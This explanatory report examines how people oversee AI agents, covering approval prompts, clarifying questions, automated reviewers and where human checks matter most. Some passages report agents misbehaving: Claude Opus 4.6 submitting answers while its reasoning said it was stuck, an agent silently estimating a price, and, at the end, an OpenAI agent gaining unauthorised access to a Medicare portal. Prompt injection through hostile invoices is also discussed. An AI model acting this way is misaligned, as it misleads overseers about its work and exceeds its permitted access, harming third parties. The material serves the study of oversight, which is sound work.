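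In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that surveyed 203 developers) found a similar gap in understanding when people decide what an agent may share. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants first picked out the data they thought a task required, then decided what the assistant could share. A quarter of those decisions included data the task didn't need. People who wrongly believed the data was necessary shared it 78% of the time, compared with 38% for those who realised it was unnecessary. Every question carried a warning that the assistant might collect too much, but many participants lacked the knowledge to tell a necessary request from an unnecessary one.

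### Which designs help

The evidence suggests that people stop checking prompts when there are too many, and that the prompts they do check often don't show them what they need. Fewer prompts help with the first problem. A user asked to approve only the billing agent's three irreversible actions will never reach 50 prompts in one task, and may take each one more seriously. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this arrangement, because its dangerous command appeared among ordinary prompts.

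A better prompt describes an action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The billing agent's prompt could display a long database command or a summary: "Permanently deletes 412 invoices, 380 of them already paid. No backup since Tuesday." Someone who can't read database code can still recognize the danger from the summary and refuse. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how.

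Describing the effects also helps with actions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which restates the user's request and shows what the next action would cause, given what the agent has already done. A comparison group saw the same evidence in an ordinary log. People using the ledger approved fewer unsafe actions, understood the situation better and decided faster, although according to the paper the difference in approvals is uncertain because there were so few participants. In the earlier example of the nightly deletion, such a screen could warn the user that saving the list will delete the invoices, if it had information about the other program.

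Inspecting changes line by line may help too. In the survey of 203 developers, those who did this were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or personal data, and changes to live systems. The researchers suggest that a list of changes gives a reviewer something concrete to check, though these developers may just be more careful.

Replacing commands with a summary of the agent's plan or process is risky. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at a large technology firm, each with 12 employees using a Microsoft web-browsing agent. In the first, the agent calculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only half of the users noticed.

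The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was right.

| Summary shown | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text linked to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

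The flowchart did worst because a sensible-looking process reassured people. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the steps seemed reasonable. The list of requirements and assumptions led participants to compare the result with what the task required, and it showed where the agent had guessed. The ranking is tentative because each design was tested on different tasks and each percentage for wrong answers is based on only about 23 judgements.

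The third study compared the standard display with one that combined the list and the full record of the agent's steps. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the combined display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the standard one. They correctly rejected wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident when they accepted wrong answers (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement contributed to this confidence, since the display ticked off any requirement that had been met according to the agent's own record.

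This weakens the argument that people should review plans because they reject so many of them. A plan also describes a process that looks reasonable. Users know their own goals best, so they can check whether a plan aims at the right one, but the flowchart result suggests they would often miss a bad step in a plausible sequence. They would have a better chance of catching it if the agent listed its assumptions, such as "I will treat invoices with the same amount and date as duplicates".

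Software could also learn a person's decisions and make them automatically. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a model that predicted their participants' sharing decisions with 85% accuracy, or 94% when limited to high-confidence predictions. With no history of a person's choices, its accuracy was 67%. Such a model would spare people many prompts, but like Hedwig, the coding agent that learns from approvals, it would also copy its users' mistakes. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may only reflect tiredness or a deadline.

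Feedback looks more promising. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they began a second round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, more of their checks were relevant to the task and they were better at recognising the defects these checks exposed, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. A company could try something similar by occasionally planting a harmless fake command among the real approval prompts and telling people when they approve it.

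### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies tested what defenders of human approval propose, which is to show people a few clearly explained prompts about consequential actions in work they care about. A good test would recruit several hundred developers who use agents in their own jobs and agree to receive planted prompts at unannounced times over a few months. The software would intercept each planted command, so approving it would have no effect.

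The researchers would randomly assign developers to four groups. Two groups would be asked to approve every action that leaves the sandbox, and two only irreversible ones. Within each pair, one group would see the raw command and the other a description of its effects. Every developer would receive several planted dangerous commands, to show whether the same people kept catching them, spaced far enough apart that developers didn't start expecting them. The researchers would also count how often developers refused harmless actions. An outside body should choose the commands and publish the analysis plan in advance, since companies that sell agents have a commercial interest in the results.

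At least half of the planted commands should be ones that an automated reviewer has already allowed. The most important number for choosing between the views is the share of the reviewer's misses that a person catches, which was about 5% in Anthropic's experiment. If a reviewer lets through 110 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, people who catch 5% of those will stop about six, while people who catch half would stop 55.

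An effect that large would be easy to detect. Telling even 5% from 15% would take only about 140 of these commands per arrangement if the responses were independent, or somewhat more if the same people answered several. If developers who saw a few clear prompts a week still caught only one in 20 of the reviewer's misses, approval would do little beyond recording who was responsible. To prevent irreversible mistakes, a company would then do better to deny the agent the tools that make them possible.

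## When a question to the user can replace a later check

Some harmful actions begin as misunderstandings. In the billing example, once the user says that only new duplicates matter, the agent no longer proposes deleting old records, so nobody has to catch that mistake in an approval prompt. A question can replace the later check only if the agent notices that it is missing information early enough for the answer to change the work, and someone is available to reply.

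### What an answer is worth as the work goes on

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how fast an answer loses its value as a task progresses. They took 84 versions of benchmark tasks, each missing some detail, and supplied the detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the task. They also ran each version with full instructions and with no answer. They tried each condition three times on up to four models, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

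The software inserted the answer as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents had no way to ask for it, which separates the value of an answer from an agent's skill at asking.

Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as the agent did more work that depended on the missing detail. They express this as a bound:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

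V(t) is how much an answer at time *t* improves the agent's chance of success, and C(t) is the share of work already committed to a guess about the missing detail. If an answer at the start would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points, an answer that comes when half the work rests on a guess can add at most 20 points. The formal definition of C includes only the actions taken so far, so C would reach 100% if the first action rested on a guess. The bound makes more sense if C is a share of the whole task.

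The bound assumes that nobody can undo committed work. The researchers also reasoned about how C grows instead of measuring it. A missing goal should affect nearly every step from the beginning, so C should rise quickly. A missing data source affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by exploring, so C should rise more slowly.

The table shows how often at least one of the three tries succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tool-use tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of repairs to real code, and TheAgentCompany of office work in a simulated firm.

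| What was missing | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input data, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input data, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
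| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through a task almost restored the success rate agents had with full instructions. At 30% most of the benefit was gone, and at 70% all of it was. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without further guidance the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. An agent that learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV used the right format from the start. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

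These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls after the first or second action. The result therefore roughly compares asking before the work starts with asking once it is under way. It doesn't show whether the billing agent, on its 200-action task, could wait for 20 actions before asking or only for two. The sample is also small. The goal figures come from 18 combinations of task and model, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a difference of five successes.

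Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about input data keeps some value until about halfway through the task. The benefit at that point is small: 0.36 against 0.33 is roughly one more success among 28 combinations. Agents did worse with an answer at 90% than with no answer, perhaps because they tried to rework a nearly finished task, though the drop could also be due to chance in a sample this small.

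The paper's abstract also claims that any answer after the midpoint does more harm than never asking, but its SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. Agents given the goal 90% of the way through a task had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for agents never given it. Late answers about input data and constraints (rules such as a date range) also led to better results than no answer. This is probably because a coding agent can edit what it has already written, so its early work isn't committed in the sense the bound assumes. Late corrections can then rescue much of the result, though some effort is wasted. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents had taken an average of 0.7 unnecessary actions when the answer came at 10%, and 10.4 when it came at 90%.

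An agent has the most reason to ask the user early when its next steps are hard to undo. An agent about to delete a user's old invoices needs to ask first, whereas one editing code in a sandbox can learn later how the user wants them handled, because its edits can be reversed.

### Whether agents ask in time

The researchers also ran 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions at any time. The prompt warned the agents that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through, which is far too late to clarify a goal on MCP-Atlas.

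These percentages vary between studies. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, created the tasks that Gulati and colleagues drew on by removing details from tasks in the same three benchmarks. They ran agents on each of the 285 incomplete versions to see whether the missing detail mattered. In their tests on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The models rank in the same order, but the rates are much higher, so the choice of tasks and the surrounding software must matter a great deal.

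Being able to ask the user questions helped most on MCP-Atlas, where Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of the incomplete tasks when it could not ask and 78% when it could. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its SWE-Bench Pro runs and did not improve, though its success rate was already 79% without asking.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The table shows how many questions the model asked in 300 MCP-Atlas runs and how much the answers raised its average score for partial progress.

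| What the agent knew about the user | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting alongside, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, while the next 80 questions added only 2.3. Differences in the instructions may explain part of this, but it suggests that a moderate number of questions gets most of the benefit. It also suggests that agents do worse when told not to ask the user questions, which matters for settings such as Claude Code's auto mode that discourage clarifying questions.

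Agents may also be less likely to notice a vague detail than a missing one. When the researchers replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently made a wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made the gap obvious. Users who want an agent to ask might do better to omit a detail than to mention it vaguely.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), presents a harder test. Like LHAW, it comes from Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. Half of its 300 tasks are database queries and half are code repairs. Each has three to five gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Some gaps are missing values (a query about "quick pit stops" never defines "quick"), others are ambiguities, and a few are contradictions. The agent can question a simulated person, who answers only if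 the question targets one of the gaps. The table again shows success within three tries.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, agent must ask | Code, full information | Code, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The scores fall so far partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. A typical task has four gaps, so if it asked about each one independently at that rate, it would ask about all four in about 14% of attempts. Real tasks are often less strict, because a wrong guess about a minor detail may not ruin the result.

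Agents can't ask all their questions at the start. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps in database tasks when it saw only the written request, compared with 61% when it could also access the database. It had to see a table's columns before it could discover that the user hadn't specified which one to use. Contradictions were the main exception, since the agent could often spot them in the request itself. An agent can therefore ask about the goal before it starts, but it will discover other gaps only as it works, after any plan review has finished.

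The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of the failures that the researchers' automated judge attributed to alignment with the request, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Software could catch some of those cases by pausing the run whenever the agent's reasoning includes a statement that it is stuck, but that wouldn't help with an agent that is confidently wrong.

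An agent also scores lower on this benchmark if it asks too many questions. The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that hit a real gap and the share of gaps that the questions uncovered. An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions would score about 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a similar incentive. They gave it 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a reward for the share of gaps it covered. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about code, and training on code improved its questions about database queries, which suggests that models can learn when to ask as a general skill.

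Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, has since ranked newer models on HiL-Bench. Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. The last two are within each other's margin of error. The ranking doesn't specify which of the benchmark's measures it uses, so the scores are better evidence of how the newer models compare with each other than of how much agents have improved. OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Trinh and colleagues want agents to behave this way, but this is the developer's own description of its model.

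### Act, ask or refuse

So far this section has considered whether the agent itself asks at the right times. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) instead uses a separate small model to choose whether to execute each proposed action, ask the user or refuse. The automated reviewers in Codex and Claude Code also consider what the user wants, but they basically either approve or reject each action.

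"Ask" is for actions that would be acceptable if the user wanted them, when the user's intent or the exact target is unclear. "Refuse" is for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants. The distinction matters in practice because a tired user may well approve an unacceptable action if a reviewer sends it to them, whereas a refusal doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

The right answer for the same action can also depend on the user. Some of the training examples included a short user profile. A cautious user might want to confirm any irreversible change, while a permissive one has approved routine work in advance. The researchers tested pairs of cases in which adding a profile changed the right answer. Safety Sentry got 88% right without the profile and 87% with it. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 73% to 57%, which suggests that its answers depended mostly on the action and too little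 on the user.

A company can adjust how readily the model asks without retraining it. Safety Sentry gives a probability to each of the three choices, and refuses if refusal is the most likely. Otherwise it calculates:

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The action runs if *q* reaches a threshold that the company sets. Suppose the model gives 56% to executing, 24% to asking and 20% to refusing, so *q* is 0.70. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a support-ticket system, so the model would ask the user in the first case and run the action in the second.

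On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7. It asked about 5% of the actions it should have run, and ran 5% of those it should have asked about. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it had trained on thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test actions, while the other models had only written instructions. On an email service it hadn't seen in training, its lead shrank to four percentage points (85% against 81%), and it asked needlessly about 16% of the routine actions.

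Even a 5% rate of needless questions could be too high in ordinary use. Only 38% of the test actions were ones that should simply run, but routine steps make up nearly all of an agent's real work. If 197 of the billing agent's 200 actions were routine, Safety Sentry would ask roughly ten needless questions, along with the three that matter. The real number may be lower, because many routine steps are plain file reads that are easy to classify. If it isn't, the user would soon be once again approving prompts without reading them.

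### Several agents waiting for one person

Every question also takes someone's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that share one person, each working on its own task and missing one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search its records for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep working or searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

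A failed search makes the next one less promising, because the answer may not be in the records at all. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and *a* the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pa(1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − a)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the answer is in the records, that *k* searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability of *k* failures, whether or not the answer is there. With *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds changes as follows:

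| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.08 |

When the agent should stop searching depends on the penalties attached to the alternatives. Suppose these are 0.1 for a search, 1 for each period of delay and 1 for the person's time to answer. If the person is available half the time, an agent that has already asked expects to wait two periods. Finding the answer itself would avoid a penalty of 3, two for the delay and one for the person's time. Another search is therefore worthwhile as long as 3 × q(k) is more than 0.1, where q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds. That holds until five searches have failed. Before it has asked, the agent must also count the penalty for interrupting the person. In this example, an agent with no other work should ask at once if that penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed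 search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

We might expect an agent with other work to put off its question, since it has something useful to do in the meantime. Wang and colleagues show that it should sometimes ask sooner. In another of their examples, a delay, an interruption and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is again available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and one search is enough to find out. The expected total costs under the model are:

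| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| The agent has one period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work loses nothing by searching first, and if the search succeeds, it doesn't need to ask anyone. An agent with other work should ask first, because searching would use a period it could spend on that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent continues. Asking first saves very little here, and it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they asked would consider this worse, even though it lowers the total cost.

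The billing agent would ask about old invoices as soon as the question comes up, then write the code that prevents new duplicates while it waits. OpenAI describes similar behaviour in Codex, where Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply.

When several agents have questions at once, somebody must decide which to answer first. A simple approach is to score each question based on its own task, such as by how urgent the task is, and answer the highest-scoring question first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score gives the best order in every case. In their counterexample, there are three tasks, the person is always available, and a search always finds the answer if the records contain it.

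| Task | Cost per period of delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, because A is urgent and keeping B waiting does little harm. The expected total loss is then 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for an expected total loss of 7.36 instead of 7.65. While the person answers B, A searches and finds its own answer three times out of four, so the person can turn straight to C. Answering A first would usually leave both B and C in the queue, because neither is likely to find its own answer.

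A and B are the same in both cases, but A should rank above B in the first and below it in the second. A score based only on each task would rank them the same way each time, so it can't be right in both. The best order depends on everyone in the queue, so agents can't work it out separately.

Finding the exact best order takes too much computation when there are many agents, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximate method that works out how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other because they share the same person. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method cost on average 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than always asking in random order.

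The 18–31% improvement is relative to crude rules. A policy that weighed each agent's own options carefully, but ignored how its question would delay the others, performed only about 1% worse on average than the full method. Most of the improvement therefore comes from individual agents making better decisions about when to search and when to ask. Coordination matters more with larger teams. In simulations with 48 tasks, the full method performed about 12% better than the policy that ignored these delays.

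The researchers also tested the method with real language models on invented purchasing tasks, with a scripted person answering. It saved an average of 11% over the policy without coordination when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but little or nothing in the other settings. These estimates are rough because each setting had only ten cases. The method also requires values for how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is free. When the researchers gave it wrong values, it still did well on average, but in one case the cost rose to 10% above the best possible.

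In the model, agents never act on a guess and every answer is correct, but real agents often guess. According to OpenAI, Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate if the user doesn't reply. A user with six agents might therefore return from lunch to find that some questions are no longer open because the agents found the answers, and others because they guessed. Guesses need more checking than answers the agents found, so agents should label their guesses.

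### What an answer leaves unchecked

The users in these experiments were simulated or scripted, and they always had the right answer ready. Real users often work out what they want only as the task progresses, so an early answer may be a first guess, and the agent may have to ask again.

Even a correct answer doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying out the work. With full information, GPT-5.4 still failed a third of the HiL-Bench coding tasks on all three tries. On the office tasks that Gulati and colleagues used, agents with full instructions succeeded at most 29% of the time, which helps explain why the timing of an answer made so little difference there. A billing agent may know exactly which invoices the user means and still write a query that selects the wrong ones. To catch this, the company would need to run tests or check the selected records before deleting them. If agents get better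 at asking about the goal, these mistakes will make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Checking the plan won't find them, because they could occur at any step.

Clarification doesn't protect against prompt injection either, since the agent may read a hostile invoice or web page after the user has answered. A clear goal may make a strange instruction easier to recognise, such as one to send customer data to an unknown address when the task concerns duplicate invoices, but an attacker can make the instruction look like part of the task. Seeking clarification may even make agents more vulnerable to prompt injection, judging by the title of a paper that Scale Labs lists.

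Pu and colleagues expect that users who trust agents to handle ambiguity will also give them wider permissions. If so, agents that misunderstand less often could do more damage when something else goes wrong. Approval prompts also guard against execution errors and attacks, so a company that dropped them because its agents had become good at asking questions would lose that protection.

The user also can't speak for everyone else, whether by answering a question or by approving an action. The user may truthfully say that the old duplicates should go while the finance department still needs them for an audit, and understanding the user better would not prevent that harm. A model like Safety Sentry could refuse the deletion, but only if it recognised that the deletion was unacceptable whatever the user intended, and deleting duplicates usually looks routine. The company would need a rule that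 sends such deletions to whoever is responsible for the records, even when the user and the agent agree.

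## Where fewer human checks matter most

A finance department can't approve every action an agent takes on its records, so it has to choose which ones a person should review. Counting unreviewed actions doesn't help much with that choice, because an agent could make 10,000 unreviewed edits to a test copy of the billing system without harming anyone, while one unreviewed deletion in the live system might destroy records an auditor needs.

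### What makes a missed check costly

Six features of an agent's work make a missed check more harmful: irreversible effects, results that are hard to verify, broad credentials, exposure to untrusted content, effects on outsiders, and a long delay before anyone notices a problem. Graded approval depends mostly on whether an action is reversible, so it can fail to account for the other five.

Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable if evidence other than the model's own account can show whether the work succeeded, followed the rules and had important side effects. Test results are evidence of this kind, but the agent's closing summary isn't. If an agent condenses 200 pages of a patient's history into one, a doctor has to read all 200 pages to be sure that nothing important is missing.

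Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, limit how much damage an agent can do, whatever its task. A billing agent with read-only access can't delete invoices, but the same agent with an administrator's password can. Credentials may also remain valid after the task ends, so Zhu and Cai treat persistence (what carries over from one task to the next) separately from the authority an agent has at any moment.

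An agent's track record is less informative when the agent reads untrusted content. An agent may process 3,000 honest invoices without a mistake, then receive one in which an attacker has hidden instructions designed to make it fail.

When a mistake affects outsiders, the user may never hear about it, since a customer who receives the wrong bill might pay it. The harm then grows until someone notices. If the billing agent puts the wrong amount on 40 invoices a day, someone who notices that evening has 40 to correct, while someone who notices after 30 days has 1,200, even though each mistake is as easy to fix as before.

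These features are most dangerous in combination. Broad credentials are less risky when the agent can't leave its sandbox, and hidden instructions in an invoice can't make the agent leak data if it has no way to send anything out.

### How often agents take risky actions

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives a rough idea of how common such actions are. Claude classified each call in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

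The 73% is probably too high. Claude judged each call from its full context, which often includes text by someone who isn't directing the agent, such as a customer whose message the agent is moderating. When Anthropic's researchers checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person when there was none. These errors mostly inflate the figure, so Anthropic treats its involvement estimates as upper bounds. Being involved "in some way" is also a much weaker condition than reviewing the action.

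However, the upper bound covers only human involvement that is visible in the data. A business may have an employee read every email its agent drafts, for example, and Anthropic can't see that review if it happens in the business's own software.

Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. The share with no apparent human involvement changed more in relative terms, rising from 13% to 33%, or to about two and a half times its level on the simplest tasks.

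A rate of 0.8% still means 8,000 irreversible actions per million calls. A company whose agents made a million calls a day would need about 17 people working eight-hour days to spend one minute on each. If people were absent from these actions as often as from the rest, at least 2,160 of the 8,000 would go ahead with nobody involved. Anthropic doesn't report how often people were involved in irreversible actions, so the real number could be much lower or higher.

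Most irreversible actions are presumably harmless, since most emails have the right content. But the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be far above 0.8%, because sampling individual calls gives more weight to long tasks. Suppose agents complete 100 coding tasks of 200 calls each, none of them irreversible, and answer 160 customer enquiries with two calls each, one to look up the account and one to send an email. About 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, but 62% of the tasks include one.

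Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Four of the groups correspond to common business uses:

| Action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
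| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The low risk score for trading is surprising. Some of the trades may have been simulated, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone executed them. Anthropic also considers the scores useful for comparing actions rather than precise measurements. The published groups leave out uses with only a few customers, so an unusual and dangerous deployment at one hospital wouldn't appear.

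### Six settings compared

The table applies the six features to common settings. The last column is an inference from those features, not the result of a test.

| Setting | Why a missed check is costly | Where a person is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Code tested before release | Costs little until release, but tests can miss defects | Before the code goes live |
| Live production systems | Broad credentials, and failures reach customers at once | Before deployments and deletions, with someone ready to reverse them |
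| Payments and trading | The money may be gone, and errors repeat quickly | When setting limits, and before unusually large payments |
| Medical records | Nobody can take back a disclosure, and errors are hard to spot | When granting access, and before a change affects care |
| Messages to customers | Outsiders may act on a message before anyone corrects it | Before unusual messages, with a sample of the rest afterwards |
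| Unattended runs with internet access | Untrusted content, and nobody there to notice | When setting access, and whenever a monitor pauses the run |

A person can't practically approve each trade when an agent makes 50 a minute. Even with a limit of $1,000 per trade, the agent could commit $500,000 in ten minutes. The company also needs a limit on the total, and software that stops the agent at that limit.

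Letting agents read freely is a problem when they handle medical records. The agents in Anthropic's medical group only retrieved and displayed records, yet Claude rated this as riskier than changing live software. A hospital that required approval only for edits would not catch an agent showing one patient's file to the wrong person. To prevent that, it would have to restrict which records the agent can open.

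Agents often send customers too many messages for a person to approve each one. If an agent sends 10,000 messages and 1% contain the same mistake, someone who carefully reads 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding it. The check comes too late to stop messages already sent, but the company can contact the customers affected and correct the remaining messages.

Anthropic's figures don't show how often unreviewed actions cause harm in any of these settings. They also mostly cover software, where people can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic says checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so its findings about how programmers supervise agents may not carry over.

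### Agent-written code that no second person reviews

Code is comparatively safe because people normally have time to check it before release, but they don't always do so. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) gives statistics on 230 agent-written pull requests merged into public repositories by early June. Each repository belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, a rough sign of outside interest. No human reviewer appeared on 44.3% of these pull requests.

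| Agent | Share with a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

Amplifying counted only reviewers other than the author, so a developer may have carefully read some of the "unreviewed" code before merging it. A colleague who clicked "approve" without reading the code would still count as a reviewer. With only 230 pull requests, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 51%, and the figures for individual agents are even less certain. Companies may also review their private code more strictly. The data don't show which unreviewed changes later caused problems, which a company would most want to know before relaxing its own rules.

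Developers can use an automated reviewer to check code that no person reads. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the one OpenAI built for Codex. By October 2025, this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Those comments led to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code.

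OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss some defects so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a suspected defect as:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Each C is a cost, and C(saved) is the cost that the developer avoids if the defect is real. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a report and a false alarm wastes another five. If catching a defect in a prototype would save 20 minutes, the reviewer should report it only when it is at least 40% sure. That threshold drops to 1% for a defect in the live billing system that would take up 1,000 minutes if missed.

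A single setting therefore can't suit both kinds of code, and OpenAI lets teams adjust it with written instructions. But the formula doesn't account for the fact that a developer who reads 99 false alarms for each real defect will probably start dismissing warnings, just as people do with approval prompts. For the billing system, having a second person read every change may be better than having one person read a hundred warnings.

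Trębacz and colleagues say merged changes now need fewer later fixes, but warn that teams may treat a clean automated review as a guarantee. The agent that writes the code and the reviewer that checks it use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds real problems in Codex's code and in people's code. The rates, 46% and 53%, are close enough that OpenAI concludes the reviewer works about equally well on both.

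### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

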